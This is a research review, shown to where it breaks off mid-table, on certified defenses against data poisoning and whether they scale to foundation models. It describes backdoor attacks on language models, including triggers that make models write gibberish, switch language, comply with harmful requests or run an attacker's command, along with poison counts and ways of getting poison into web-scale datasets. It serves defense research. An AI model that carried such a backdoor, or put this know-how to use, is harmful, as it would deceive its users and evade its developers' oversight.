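# Can certified defenses against data poisoning scale to foundation models?

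## Data poisoning, certificates and how foundation models are trained

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model in which someone adds, removes or alters training examples so that the model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that one developer trains and many others adapt to their own tasks. They are especially exposed because their training data runs to trillions of words and word fragments, more than people can read, and much of it comes from the public web.

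A certified defense is a training method with a mathematically proven limit on what an attacker can achieve by changing a stated number of training examples. Researchers developed these proofs on small image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The proofs may not carry over to a model that writes text and was trained in several rounds on different kinds of data.

### What an attacker can aim for

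An attacker can poison a classifier that reads road signs by picking some of the training photographs of stop signs, digitally adding a small sticker to each, and changing their labels from "stop" to, say, "speed limit". The developer trains on the mixed set without noticing. The model then reads a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign, but it still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so a test on clean photographs doesn't reveal the attack. The hidden behavior is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. The number of doctored photographs is the poison count, and their share of the training set is the poison rate. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first poisoning of a deep neural network to a 2017 experiment with stickers on stop signs.

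An untargeted attack aims to reduce the model's overall performance. A targeted attack leaves overall performance alone and causes errors on particular inputs, such as photographs of one junction, without changing those inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, uses roughly these distinctions but calls untargeted attacks "indiscriminate". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls them "availability" attacks and groups targeted and backdoor attacks under "integrity".

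A backdoor attack also requires the trigger to reach the model when somebody uses it. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) therefore lists access to the input among the things a backdoor attacker needs. With language models, the attacker can need almost no such access. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a model that operates a computer through typed commands. One of their triggers was a kind of file path that the victim's own request supplies, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything at the time of use.

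The difference between untargeted and targeted attacks is also larger for generated text than for classification. A classifier with ten classes has only nine wrong answers, so an attacker who can force any change is often close to forcing a chosen one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, contrast this with a language model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words), each picked from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which gives 50,000 to the power of 100 possible outputs. Most changes to such an output are harmless rewording, but a few are dangerous, and a proof against the dangerous changes differs from a proof against the harmless ones.

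### Why filters keep failing

Most defenses against poisoning are empirical, meaning their designers test them against known attacks and report how many they stop. The most common type filters out training examples that look odd.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks against five such filters. One filter discards any example that lies far from its fifth-nearest neighbor. Poisoned examples can pass this test if they are placed in a tight cluster, because each one then has the others as neighbors. Other filters measure something harder to shift, such as the distance to the average of a class. The researchers got past those by writing the filter's rule into the attack as a constraint and searching for the most damaging examples that satisfied it. With the filters running and 3 percent poisoned data, the error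 of a simple linear classifier rose from 3 to 24 percent on a spam dataset and from 12 to 29 percent on film reviews. Older attacks, which were designed without considering filters, failed in the same tests, so an evaluation that used only those attacks would have made the filters look sound.

Attackers have repeatedly got around empirical defenses. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) named four backdoor defenses that had already been beaten by attacks designed to evade them, and predicted that new empirical defenses would fail the same way. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) reported an attack on language models that survived all 11 data-level defenses they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every training example. These results don't prove that a good filter is impossible, but they do mean that a filter's record against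 past attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against the next one.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate replaces the list of tested attacks with a statement about all possible training sets of a certain kind. Write D for the training set that the developer used, and F(D, x) for the output on input x after training on D. The symmetric difference of two datasets, D △ D′, is the collection of examples that appear in one of them but not in both. A certificate of radius r for the input x is a proof that

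F(D′, x) = F(D, x) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r.

The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the proof holds. The proof covers every dataset D′ within that radius, even if the attacker produced it with a method not yet invented. The guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy either. Ghitu and Wicker assume an attacker who knows the data, the model's architecture, the order of training and all the settings, as do Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*.

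The proof covers only attacks within its threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change. An attacker can fall outside it by altering more than r examples or by tampering with something outside D, such as model weights that the developer downloaded. The proof also requires that F always produce the same output from the same data, which takes some care to achieve in real training code.

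Under symmetric difference, inserting or removing an example counts as 1. Replacing an example counts as 2, because the old version leaves the set and the new one enters it, and changing a label counts as a replacement. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the standard defense of this type (DPA), in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the answer. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, it certified at least half of the test images at radius 9. That radius covers nine inserted photographs, or 0.018 percent of the training set, but only four replaced ones.

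Figures from different threat models are not comparable. In the same work, Levine and Feizi present a variant for attackers who can change only labels, where each changed label counts as 1. On CIFAR-10, this variant certifies against 392 changed labels, while the general method certifies against 9 insertions or removals. Much of that gap comes from assuming that the images have not been tampered with.

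To sum up a whole test set, researchers report certified accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model both answers correctly and certifies at radius r. At radius 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as r grows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment it starts at about 70 percent and reaches 50 percent at radius 9. The figure is a floor on accuracy under attack, for two reasons. The certified radius is a lower bound, so an input without a certificate may be perfectly safe. Levine and Feizi also give the attacker a fresh budget for each test input, although spoiling two different inputs may take two different sets of poison. (Some earlier work used "certified defense" for a guarantee about average accuracy, on the assumption that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. That kind of guarantee does not attach to any single input.)

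The equation above does not depend on the correct label. If the model misreads a yield sign and the certificate for that photograph has radius 9, the certificate guarantees that adding or removing nine training examples would not have corrected the mistake. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because experimenters know the true labels in a test. In everyday use nobody knows them, and a user sees certificates on both right and wrong answers.

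D may already contain poisoned data, as Ghitu and Wicker point out for all voting methods. If an attacker has added five photographs to the training set, removing them gives a dataset at distance 5. That is within a radius of 9, so the certified output is the one that clean data would have produced. If the attacker has instead added 2,000 photographs of stop signs with stickers, the clean dataset is far outside the radius. The model may well answer "speed limit" for a stop sign with a sticker, and that answer can have a valid certificate because adding or removing nine photographs would not change it. Each certificate also covers only one input, so a certificate for the plain stop sign does not protect the same sign with a sticker on it.

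### The stages of training

Foundation models learn from several datasets in turn, which complicates the use of a single symbol D. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text from web crawls, books and articles, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the later steps for OLMo, a family of openly documented language models. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions by continuing next-token prediction on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then adjusts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO)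 trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model. A final round of reinforcement learning may follow, in which a fixed program checks each answer, for example in mathematics.

Many organizations adapt a finished model, called the backbone, instead of training one from scratch. They often freeze its weights to save computation. One option is to add an adapter, a small set of new weights, to the frozen backbone and train only those weights. LoRA is the best-known adapter design. Another option is a linear probe, in which the backbone turns each input into a list of numbers and the developer trains just a linear classifier on them. Levine and Feizi's variant for changed labels already worked this way on CIFAR-10. It learned features once from all the photographs, without labels, and then fitted many small linear classifiers to those features.

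| Stage | One training example | Weights that change | Who could alter the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A web page, book or code file | All | Anyone who can put text on a page that crawlers visit |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A prompt with a response | All, or an adapter | Crowdworkers and contributors to public datasets |
| Preference training | A prompt with a chosen and a rejected response | All, or an adapter | The people who compare responses |
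| Linear probe | An input with a label | The linear classifier | Whoever supplies the labeled examples |

Evidence of exposure is strongest for pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how likely a comment under a web page is to end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters developers use to clean such data. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 percent, about twice Wikipedia's share (0.067 percent) of the documents in the pretraining set used for comparison.

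Real tampering has also begun, mostly by people who object to AI companies collecting their work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that feed crawlers endless generated pages or subtly wrong text and code. They found 564 such documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. One tool serves computer code, and two thirds of the samples contained errors such as broken logic. A standard cleaning procedure let through 93.6 percent of that code, compared with 95.0 percent of genuine code. These findings show that outsiders can get material into a pretraining dataset, but not that the material has changed a model.

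Accounts of fine-tuning data differ. Hu and colleagues regard it as usually private and safe, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes organizations that typically collect instruction data from crowdworkers or open-source communities and struggle to vet it. Both can be right about different developers, because a large laboratory can control who writes its examples, while a small company that downloads a public dataset has little idea who contributed to it.

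Training on clean data at a later stage does not reliably remove poison from an earlier one. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data of a model with 4 billion parameters and kept all later training data clean. They then tried each prompt containing the trigger 32 times and measured the share of prompts that produced the attacker's command at least once. That share was 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after the final reinforcement learning. Graf and colleagues found that the effect faded more when the poison taught a preference for one company over another. Supervised fine-tuning left about 40 percent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15 percent in one with 709 million. How much survives seems to depend on what the poison teaches. A proof that covers only the fine-tuning data does not rule out these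 effects, because it takes the pretrained model as given.

Some attacks bypass the training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tampered weights and malicious adapters among the risks of passing models from one organization to another. Fendley and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" for cases where the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over the resulting model. In those cases, no bound on the number of altered examples applies.

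A claim that a foundation model has a certified defense is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training stage, the kind of output, the radius, and the effect on computation and accuracy. The stage determines which dataset the proof covers and whether one "example" is a web page or a pair of responses. The guaranteed output might be a class label, a single token, a whole answer, or the absence of some harmful phrase. The radius has to be comparable to the number of poisoned examples attackers need, which can be a few hundred documents for a backdoor in a language model. Certification also usually requires extra computation and lowers accuracy, so the question is for which stages, outputs and radii a developer can get a guarantee while keeping both acceptable.

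## How a vote among separately trained models gives a guarantee

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on each answer. Adding or removing one training example affects only one model, so the winning answer's lead over the runner-up determines how many such changes the answer is certain to survive. A single model trained on the whole dataset might change its answer when one example changes, and nobody can retrain it on every possible poisoned dataset to check.

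### From training set to vote

Levine and Feizi start with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a whole number. For photographs, they add up the pixel values. They then divide this number by k, the number of shards, and the remainder determines which shard the example goes to. With ten shards, a photograph whose pixel values sum to 48,217 goes to shard 7.

The rule that assigns an example to a shard can use only that example's content. If the developer instead put the first thousand photographs in one shard, the next thousand in another, and so on, an attacker who inserted one photograph at the front of the list would push a photograph across every boundary and so change every shard. With hashing, the new photograph changes only the shard it lands in. The examples can be statistically dependent on each other. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and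 Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, whose nodes and links depend on each other, provided that no object influences which shard another object goes to.

The hash function does not need to be secret. An attacker who knows it can add up the pixel values and choose the shard in which each poisoned photograph lands, but the proof already assumes the most harmful placement, which is one poisoned photograph per shard. Other placements are less harmful because even 500 poisoned photographs in the same shard would give the attacker control of only one vote.

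The developer then trains one base model on each shard. To make training deterministic, Levine and Feizi first sort the examples in each shard and use the shard's number as the random seed. Every base model classifies each input, and the class with the most votes wins, even without a majority. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

### Why the margin is a certificate

Write n₁ for the votes of the winning class and n₂ for the votes of the runner-up. Let t be 1 if the runner-up has the lower class number, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The certificate is

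r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. (With several rivals, the runner-up is the one with the largest n₂ + t.)

If any dataset D′ differs from the developer's dataset D by at most r inserted or removed examples, then at most r shards differ, because each example belongs to one shard. If a shard is the same in both datasets, training produces the same base model and the same vote, so at most r votes can change. The most harmful change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by 2, so r changes narrow it by at most 2r. The formula sets r so that the winner still comes out ahead or wins the tie.

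Suppose ten base models classify a photograph of a stop sign. Five predict "stop", three predict "speed limit" and two predict "yield", and the classes are numbered in that order. The margin is 2, so r = 1. An attacker who switches one model from "stop" to "speed limit" produces a 4 to 4 tie, which "stop" wins because it has the lower number. Switching two makes the vote 3 to 5 and changes the result. If "speed limit" had the lower number, it would win the tie and r would be 0.

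Editing a photograph counts as two changes, removing the old version and adding the new one, so a radius of 1 does not cover it. The edit alters the pixel sum, which can move the photograph to a different shard and change the votes of both shards' models.

The largest possible margin is k, when all the base models agree, so r can never exceed k/2. In the example, a unanimous vote would give a radius of 5. This ceiling depends on the number of models, not the amount of data. With 50 shards, the vote can certify at most 25 changes, whether the dataset holds 50,000 photographs or 50 billion web pages. To certify an answer against 300 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 600 base models, and with exactly 600, all of them would have to agree.

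### Results on digits, objects and traffic signs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (39,209 photographs in 43 classes). The median certified radius in the table is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50 percent.

| Dataset | Shards (k) | Examples per shard | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius | Ceiling (k/2) |
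|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 500 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 50 |

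The best median radius is 509 on MNIST, 20 on traffic signs and 9 on CIFAR-10. The datasets are similar in size, but they differ in how many examples a base model needs to learn the task. Splitting MNIST into 1,200 shards or CIFAR-10 into 1,000 leaves 50 images per shard, about five for each of ten classes. Base models trained on that many images correctly classify 77 percent of MNIST's handwritten digits but only 23 percent of CIFAR-10's photographs, where guessing would give 10 percent. A developer can therefore split MNIST into thousands of shards, while the best median radius on CIFAR-10 comes from using 50 shards.

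With 50 shards, the certified radius can be at most 25 on both traffic signs and CIFAR-10, but the radii for traffic signs come much closer to that limit. Road signs follow standard designs, so a base model can reach 74 percent accuracy with about 18 photographs of each. On CIFAR-10, 100 photographs of each class give only 56 percent, and the models disagree more often. The method can also fail suddenly. On traffic signs, going from 50 to 100 shards doubles the limit but leaves about nine photographs per class, and the median radius drops from 20 to 4.

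A base model doesn't have to be very accurate for the vote to work. With 3,000 shards on MNIST, a typical model is wrong about half the time, but the vote is right for 93 percent of the images because the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. The wrong votes still reduce the margin, so the median radius in this setting is only a third of the ceiling.

The best number of shards also depends on the size of the attack the developer wants to defend against. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports certified accuracy for DPA on CIFAR-10 at several radii. At radius 10, ensembles with 50 and 250 shards do about equally well, certifying 46.4 and 44.3 percent of the images. At radius 20, the smaller ensemble certifies 19.4 percent and the larger one 34.0 percent. The larger ensemble is less accurate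 on clean data but protects better against larger attacks.

### Other ways to divide the data and count the votes

Wang and colleagues proposed Finite Aggregation, which lets the training subsets overlap. It cuts the data into kd small pieces and copies each piece into d of kd larger subsets, with one base model per subset. Each model is still trained on about 1/k of the data, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the models. But the developer knows which d models are trained on each piece. If some of those models already vote for the runner-up or a third class, corrupting all d of them gains the attacker less than the two votes per model that the DPA proof assumes. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, this raised certified accuracy at radius 10 from 46.4 to 50.3 percent, but it required 1,600 base models, compared with 50 for DPA.

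*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) keeps DPA's training method but adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. DPA ignores how a model scores those two classes if it voted for neither. A neural network scores every class, so in the second round each model's vote goes to whichever of the two it scores higher. In the stop sign example, the two models that voted "yield" would now vote for either "stop" or "speed limit". If both score "stop" higher, the count becomes 7 to 3.

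The certificate has to cover more than this second count, because an attacker could also push "stop" out in the first round, or get "yield" into the second round and make it win there. Rezaei and colleagues calculate the smallest successful attack of each kind and base the certificate on the smallest of these. In the example, the radius rises from 1 to 2 if at least two of the three "speed limit" models score "stop" above "yield". On CIFAR-10, the method added up to 3.14 percentage points to DPA's certified accuracy without further training, though accuracy on clean data can fall slightly.

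Rezaei and colleagues got larger gains by also improving the base models. They trained several models on each shard with different random seeds and averaged their scores before the vote. With 16 models per shard and k = 50, this certified 27.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 20, compared with 19.9 percent for Finite Aggregation with the same number of models. With 32 models per shard, the figure was 47.6 percent. The same increase in models added less than half a percentage point on traffic signs, so it is unclear how much of the CIFAR-10 increase is due to the extra models.

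Bagging is an older method that trains each base model on a random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that it has a certificate too. Let N be the size of the training set and m the size of each sample. If an attacker modifies r examples, a random sample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/N)^m. The remaining samples are contaminated, and at worst each of them moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. The answer is therefore safe as long as

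2 × [1 − (1 − r/N)^m] < p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a model trained on a random sample votes for the winner and for the runner-up. On MNIST with m = 100 and r = 100, about 15 percent of samples are contaminated, so a lead of 31 percentage points is enough.

Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 such models and certified 91.1 percent of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples, counting an edited example as one change. DPA with 1,200 shards certifies slightly more against 100 inserted images (92.1 percent), but it counts each edit as two changes, so 100 edited images require a radius of 200, where it certifies 86.5 percent. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that DPA certifies more than 46 percent of test images against ten inserted examples, while bagging certifies less than 40 percent. Bagging's certificates have a small chance of being wrong, because the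 developer has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of models. Wang and colleagues point out that this risk accumulates in a service that keeps receiving new inputs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replaced the random sampling with hashing and certified a whole test set at once, by calculating how many predictions a single set of poisoned examples could change. Certified accuracy is usually calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of changes for each test image. This assumption makes little difference when the attacker can make only one change. For DPA on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found a certified accuracy of 67.9 percent under this assumption and 68.8 percent when the attacker had to use the same change against every image.

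All of these methods still need many base models that are reasonably accurate when trained on a small part of the data. Bagging, for example, has a ceiling similar to k/2. Even if every possible sample produced the same answer, bagging with samples of 100 MNIST images could certify robustness to at most 414 modified examples, and larger samples would lower that number.

The ceiling rests on the pessimistic assumption that a single changed example can change any base model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for attackers who can change only labels. It calculates how many changed labels each base model can withstand, then searches for the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. If every model in the stop sign example needed at least four changed labels,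 the attacker would have to change at least eight to corrupt two models, and the radius would be 7. On CIFAR-10, ten shards certified up to 26.5 percent more changed labels at the median than 1,000 shards did under the usual assumption. This is the strongest evidence so far that heavy partitioning may be unnecessary. However, the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, which are a mathematical idealization, and it does not cover inserted or altered inputs.

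### A limit on what any defense can tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed a limit on every defense, whether or not it uses voting, which may explain why better voting rules have brought gains of only a few percentage points. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs at least n clean examples to predict an input accurately. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defense can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor, and still be accurate on that input. It assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove examples.

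The intuition for the limit on how much poisoning a model can tolerate comes from sampling. Suppose a model needs at least n examples to learn to classify an input. If N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so any sample large enough to learn from is likely to be contaminated. The limit applies to each input separately, so predictions for an easily recognized digit such as 1 should withstand more poisoning than predictions for an 8, which a model can confuse with a 6 or a 9.

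Wang and colleagues proved matching limits for some simplified tasks. In one, the inputs fall into perfectly separated groups and the learner only has to find out each group's label. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner has to memorize every label. A more general argument uses two possible data distributions with different correct answers. If they are separated by a small total variation distance δ (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make a dataset from one distribution look like a dataset from the other by changing, on average, δN of its N examples. But 1/δ is only a minimum, and some pairs of distributions take many more examples to distinguish. The argument therefore supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it for real tasks such as recognizing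 photographs.

If the conjecture holds, DPA is already close to the best possible defense for a given learning method. Dividing N examples into N/n shards gives each base model the n examples it needs. The correct answer then leads the vote by some fixed margin, and the certified radius is that margin times half the number of shards, which is again proportional to N/n. A better voting method could double the radius, since the conjecture ignores constant factors, but it couldn't make the radius grow faster with the size of the dataset. A much larger improvement would have to come from reducing n.

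Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only how the base models learn. They applied a stronger set of image distortions to the training photographs so that each model learned more from the same data. On CIFAR-10, the base models reached the same accuracy as before with half as many photographs. This allowed twice as many shards and roughly doubled the attack size that DPA could certify at similar accuracy. On traffic signs, the models needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the certified attack size more than tripled.

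Defenses based on nearest neighbors, which label an image according to the most similar training images, had tolerated far more poison than DPA in settings where low accuracy was acceptable. This was an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. Wang and colleagues then used a nearest-neighbor method as the base model inside DPA and got similar robustness. The advantage had come from a learning method that needed less data, as the conjecture predicts.

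Under the conjecture, the number of poisoned examples a defense can tolerate on a fixed task can grow in proportion to the dataset, but the tolerable fraction stays near 1/n. A classifier built on a pretrained backbone may need only a few labeled examples per class, so n is small and the data can be split into many shards. Pretraining the backbone, however, has a very large n. If a model needed half of its training data before it worked, N/n would be 2, and the conjecture implies that no defense could guarantee its accuracy against more than a handful of poisoned examples.

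## How many poisoned documents are enough against a language model

A certificate is useful only if its radius is at least the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, attacks get harder as models grow, because larger models train on more data and 0.1 percent of it is more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) and found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried.

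### Seventy-two pretrained models

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, the team also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, which makes 72 models.

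The backdoor causes a model to write gibberish when its input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. An attacker could put the trigger on a website so that a backdoored model fails when it retrieves the site's pages. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

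The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for text whose tokens are improbable given the ones before them. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 means the text has visibly degraded. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

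The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016 percent for the 13B model. Charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, show a larger increase for the 13B model (400 to 500) than for the 600M model (about 240). If the poison rate determined success, the 13B model should have been much harder to attack.

The experiment did not establish that 250 is the minimum. The same charts show that perplexity began to climb steeply after the 7B and 13B models had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and after the 600M model had trained on roughly 150 to 250. A run with 150 or 200 documents might therefore have succeeded against the larger models, but the team did not try one.

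### A different backdoor, and what clean training does to it

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with checkpoints published from throughout training, from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1 and 5 percent. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar backdoor success rates, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

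In another test, the team took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end, and trained each on batches that contained only poisoned text. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. But a Pythia batch holds 1,024 text samples, so four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned ones, far more than 250. Part of the reason is that, as the team found, an attack needs more poisoned samples when each batch contains more of them. This may be because the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates. The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs may stay constant as the dataset grows but still depend heavily on the backdoor and on how the poison is spread.

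Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Over at least 1,700 steps, the rate of decline depended on how the team had mixed in the poison, but three mixtures were too few to reveal a pattern. In the 72-model experiment, the poisoned documents were spread randomly throughout training. An attacker whose documents all came early might need more.

### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

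Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one run with 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the model complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

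The researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model answer in German more than 80 percent of the time. According to a formula fitted to these runs, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, although other formulas might fit as well. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, had a larger effect. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

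In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold with poison that contains no harmful answers. They added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each with the single word "Sure". After training on about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters replied "Sure" to nearly every triggered request and often went on to give the harmful answer. The threshold barely changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to say "Sure", but it usually didn't go on to give the harmful answer.

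### Does the count hold for larger models and worse behavior?

The pretraining result covers simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Developers now train much larger models on trillions of tokens, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues at that scale or for more harmful behavior. The study also didn't put its pretrained models through full post-training, so it doesn't show how many documents an attacker needs for a backdoor to survive in the finished model.

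Later work gives some support to the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.001 percent of the pretraining tokens to make models prefer one company over another. Before fine-tuning, this shifted the preferences of a 65M model by 3.0 percentage points and those of a 1.3B model by 11.2. The larger model trained on 20 times as much text, and so on 20 times as much poison, which would explain the bigger effect if the count matters. Larger models could also learn more from each example.

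Hu and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. They tried to make an agent run an attacker's command, a more complex behavior than writing gibberish, and with 250 documents the backdoor never worked at any of three model sizes. With 2,500, the command appeared for at most 1.4 percent of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The success rate of more than 90 percent required about 500,000 documents. These results are not directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training, used shorter documents and ran each low-count test only once. They still show that a certificate for 250 documents would not cover some serious attacks.

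### Getting poison into the dataset

All of these experiments start with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could put it there.

Carlini and colleagues' first method exploits datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images. When a domain's registration expires, anyone can buy the domain and serve different images at the old addresses. They checked the domains in ten such datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

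The second method targets datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but a copy made before the revert preserves it. The official copying process goes through articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article and edit that article just beforehand. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens.

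Both methods have simple countermeasures. Six of the ten image datasets adopted cryptographic hashes, which let users detect and discard any changed image, although they also reject harmless changes such as resizing. A hash check can stop 40,000 replaced images, far beyond the radius of any voting defense described so far. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or delaying new edits until moderators have time to revert bad ones.

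Web comments are harder to control. Graf and colleagues estimated an inclusion rate of 0.13 percent, so an attacker who wants 250 comments in a training set would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages. Allowing for a lower rate, they put the number between 100,000 and 1 million, and they consider this feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements would not work, because their text usually loads only after a crawler has saved the page.

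The comparison with 250 documents probably makes comments look more effective than they are. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also avoided posting on real websites, so their estimate does not account for protections against bots. Some developers use another model to rewrite web text before training. In tests, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies.

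Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited more by access to training data than by the number of documents they could insert, since someone who can guarantee that one page is included can always make that page longer. Voting defenses handle this case well because a longer page still counts as one change, provided the developer assigns whole documents to shards.

### How many shards a radius of 250 needs

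Since each poisoned document can narrow the margin by two votes, a radius of 250 requires a lead of 500 votes, or 501 if the runner-up would win a tie. Write m for the winner's lead as a fraction of all votes. To certify radius r, the developer needs

k ≥ (2r + 1) / m

shards. If all base models agree, m is 1 and the developer needs 501 of them. If the winner leads by half the votes, for example with 75 percent against 25 percent, the number is 1,002.

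| Attack | Poisoned examples | Shards if the vote is unanimous | Shards if the lead is half the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: gibberish | 250 | 501 | 1,002 |
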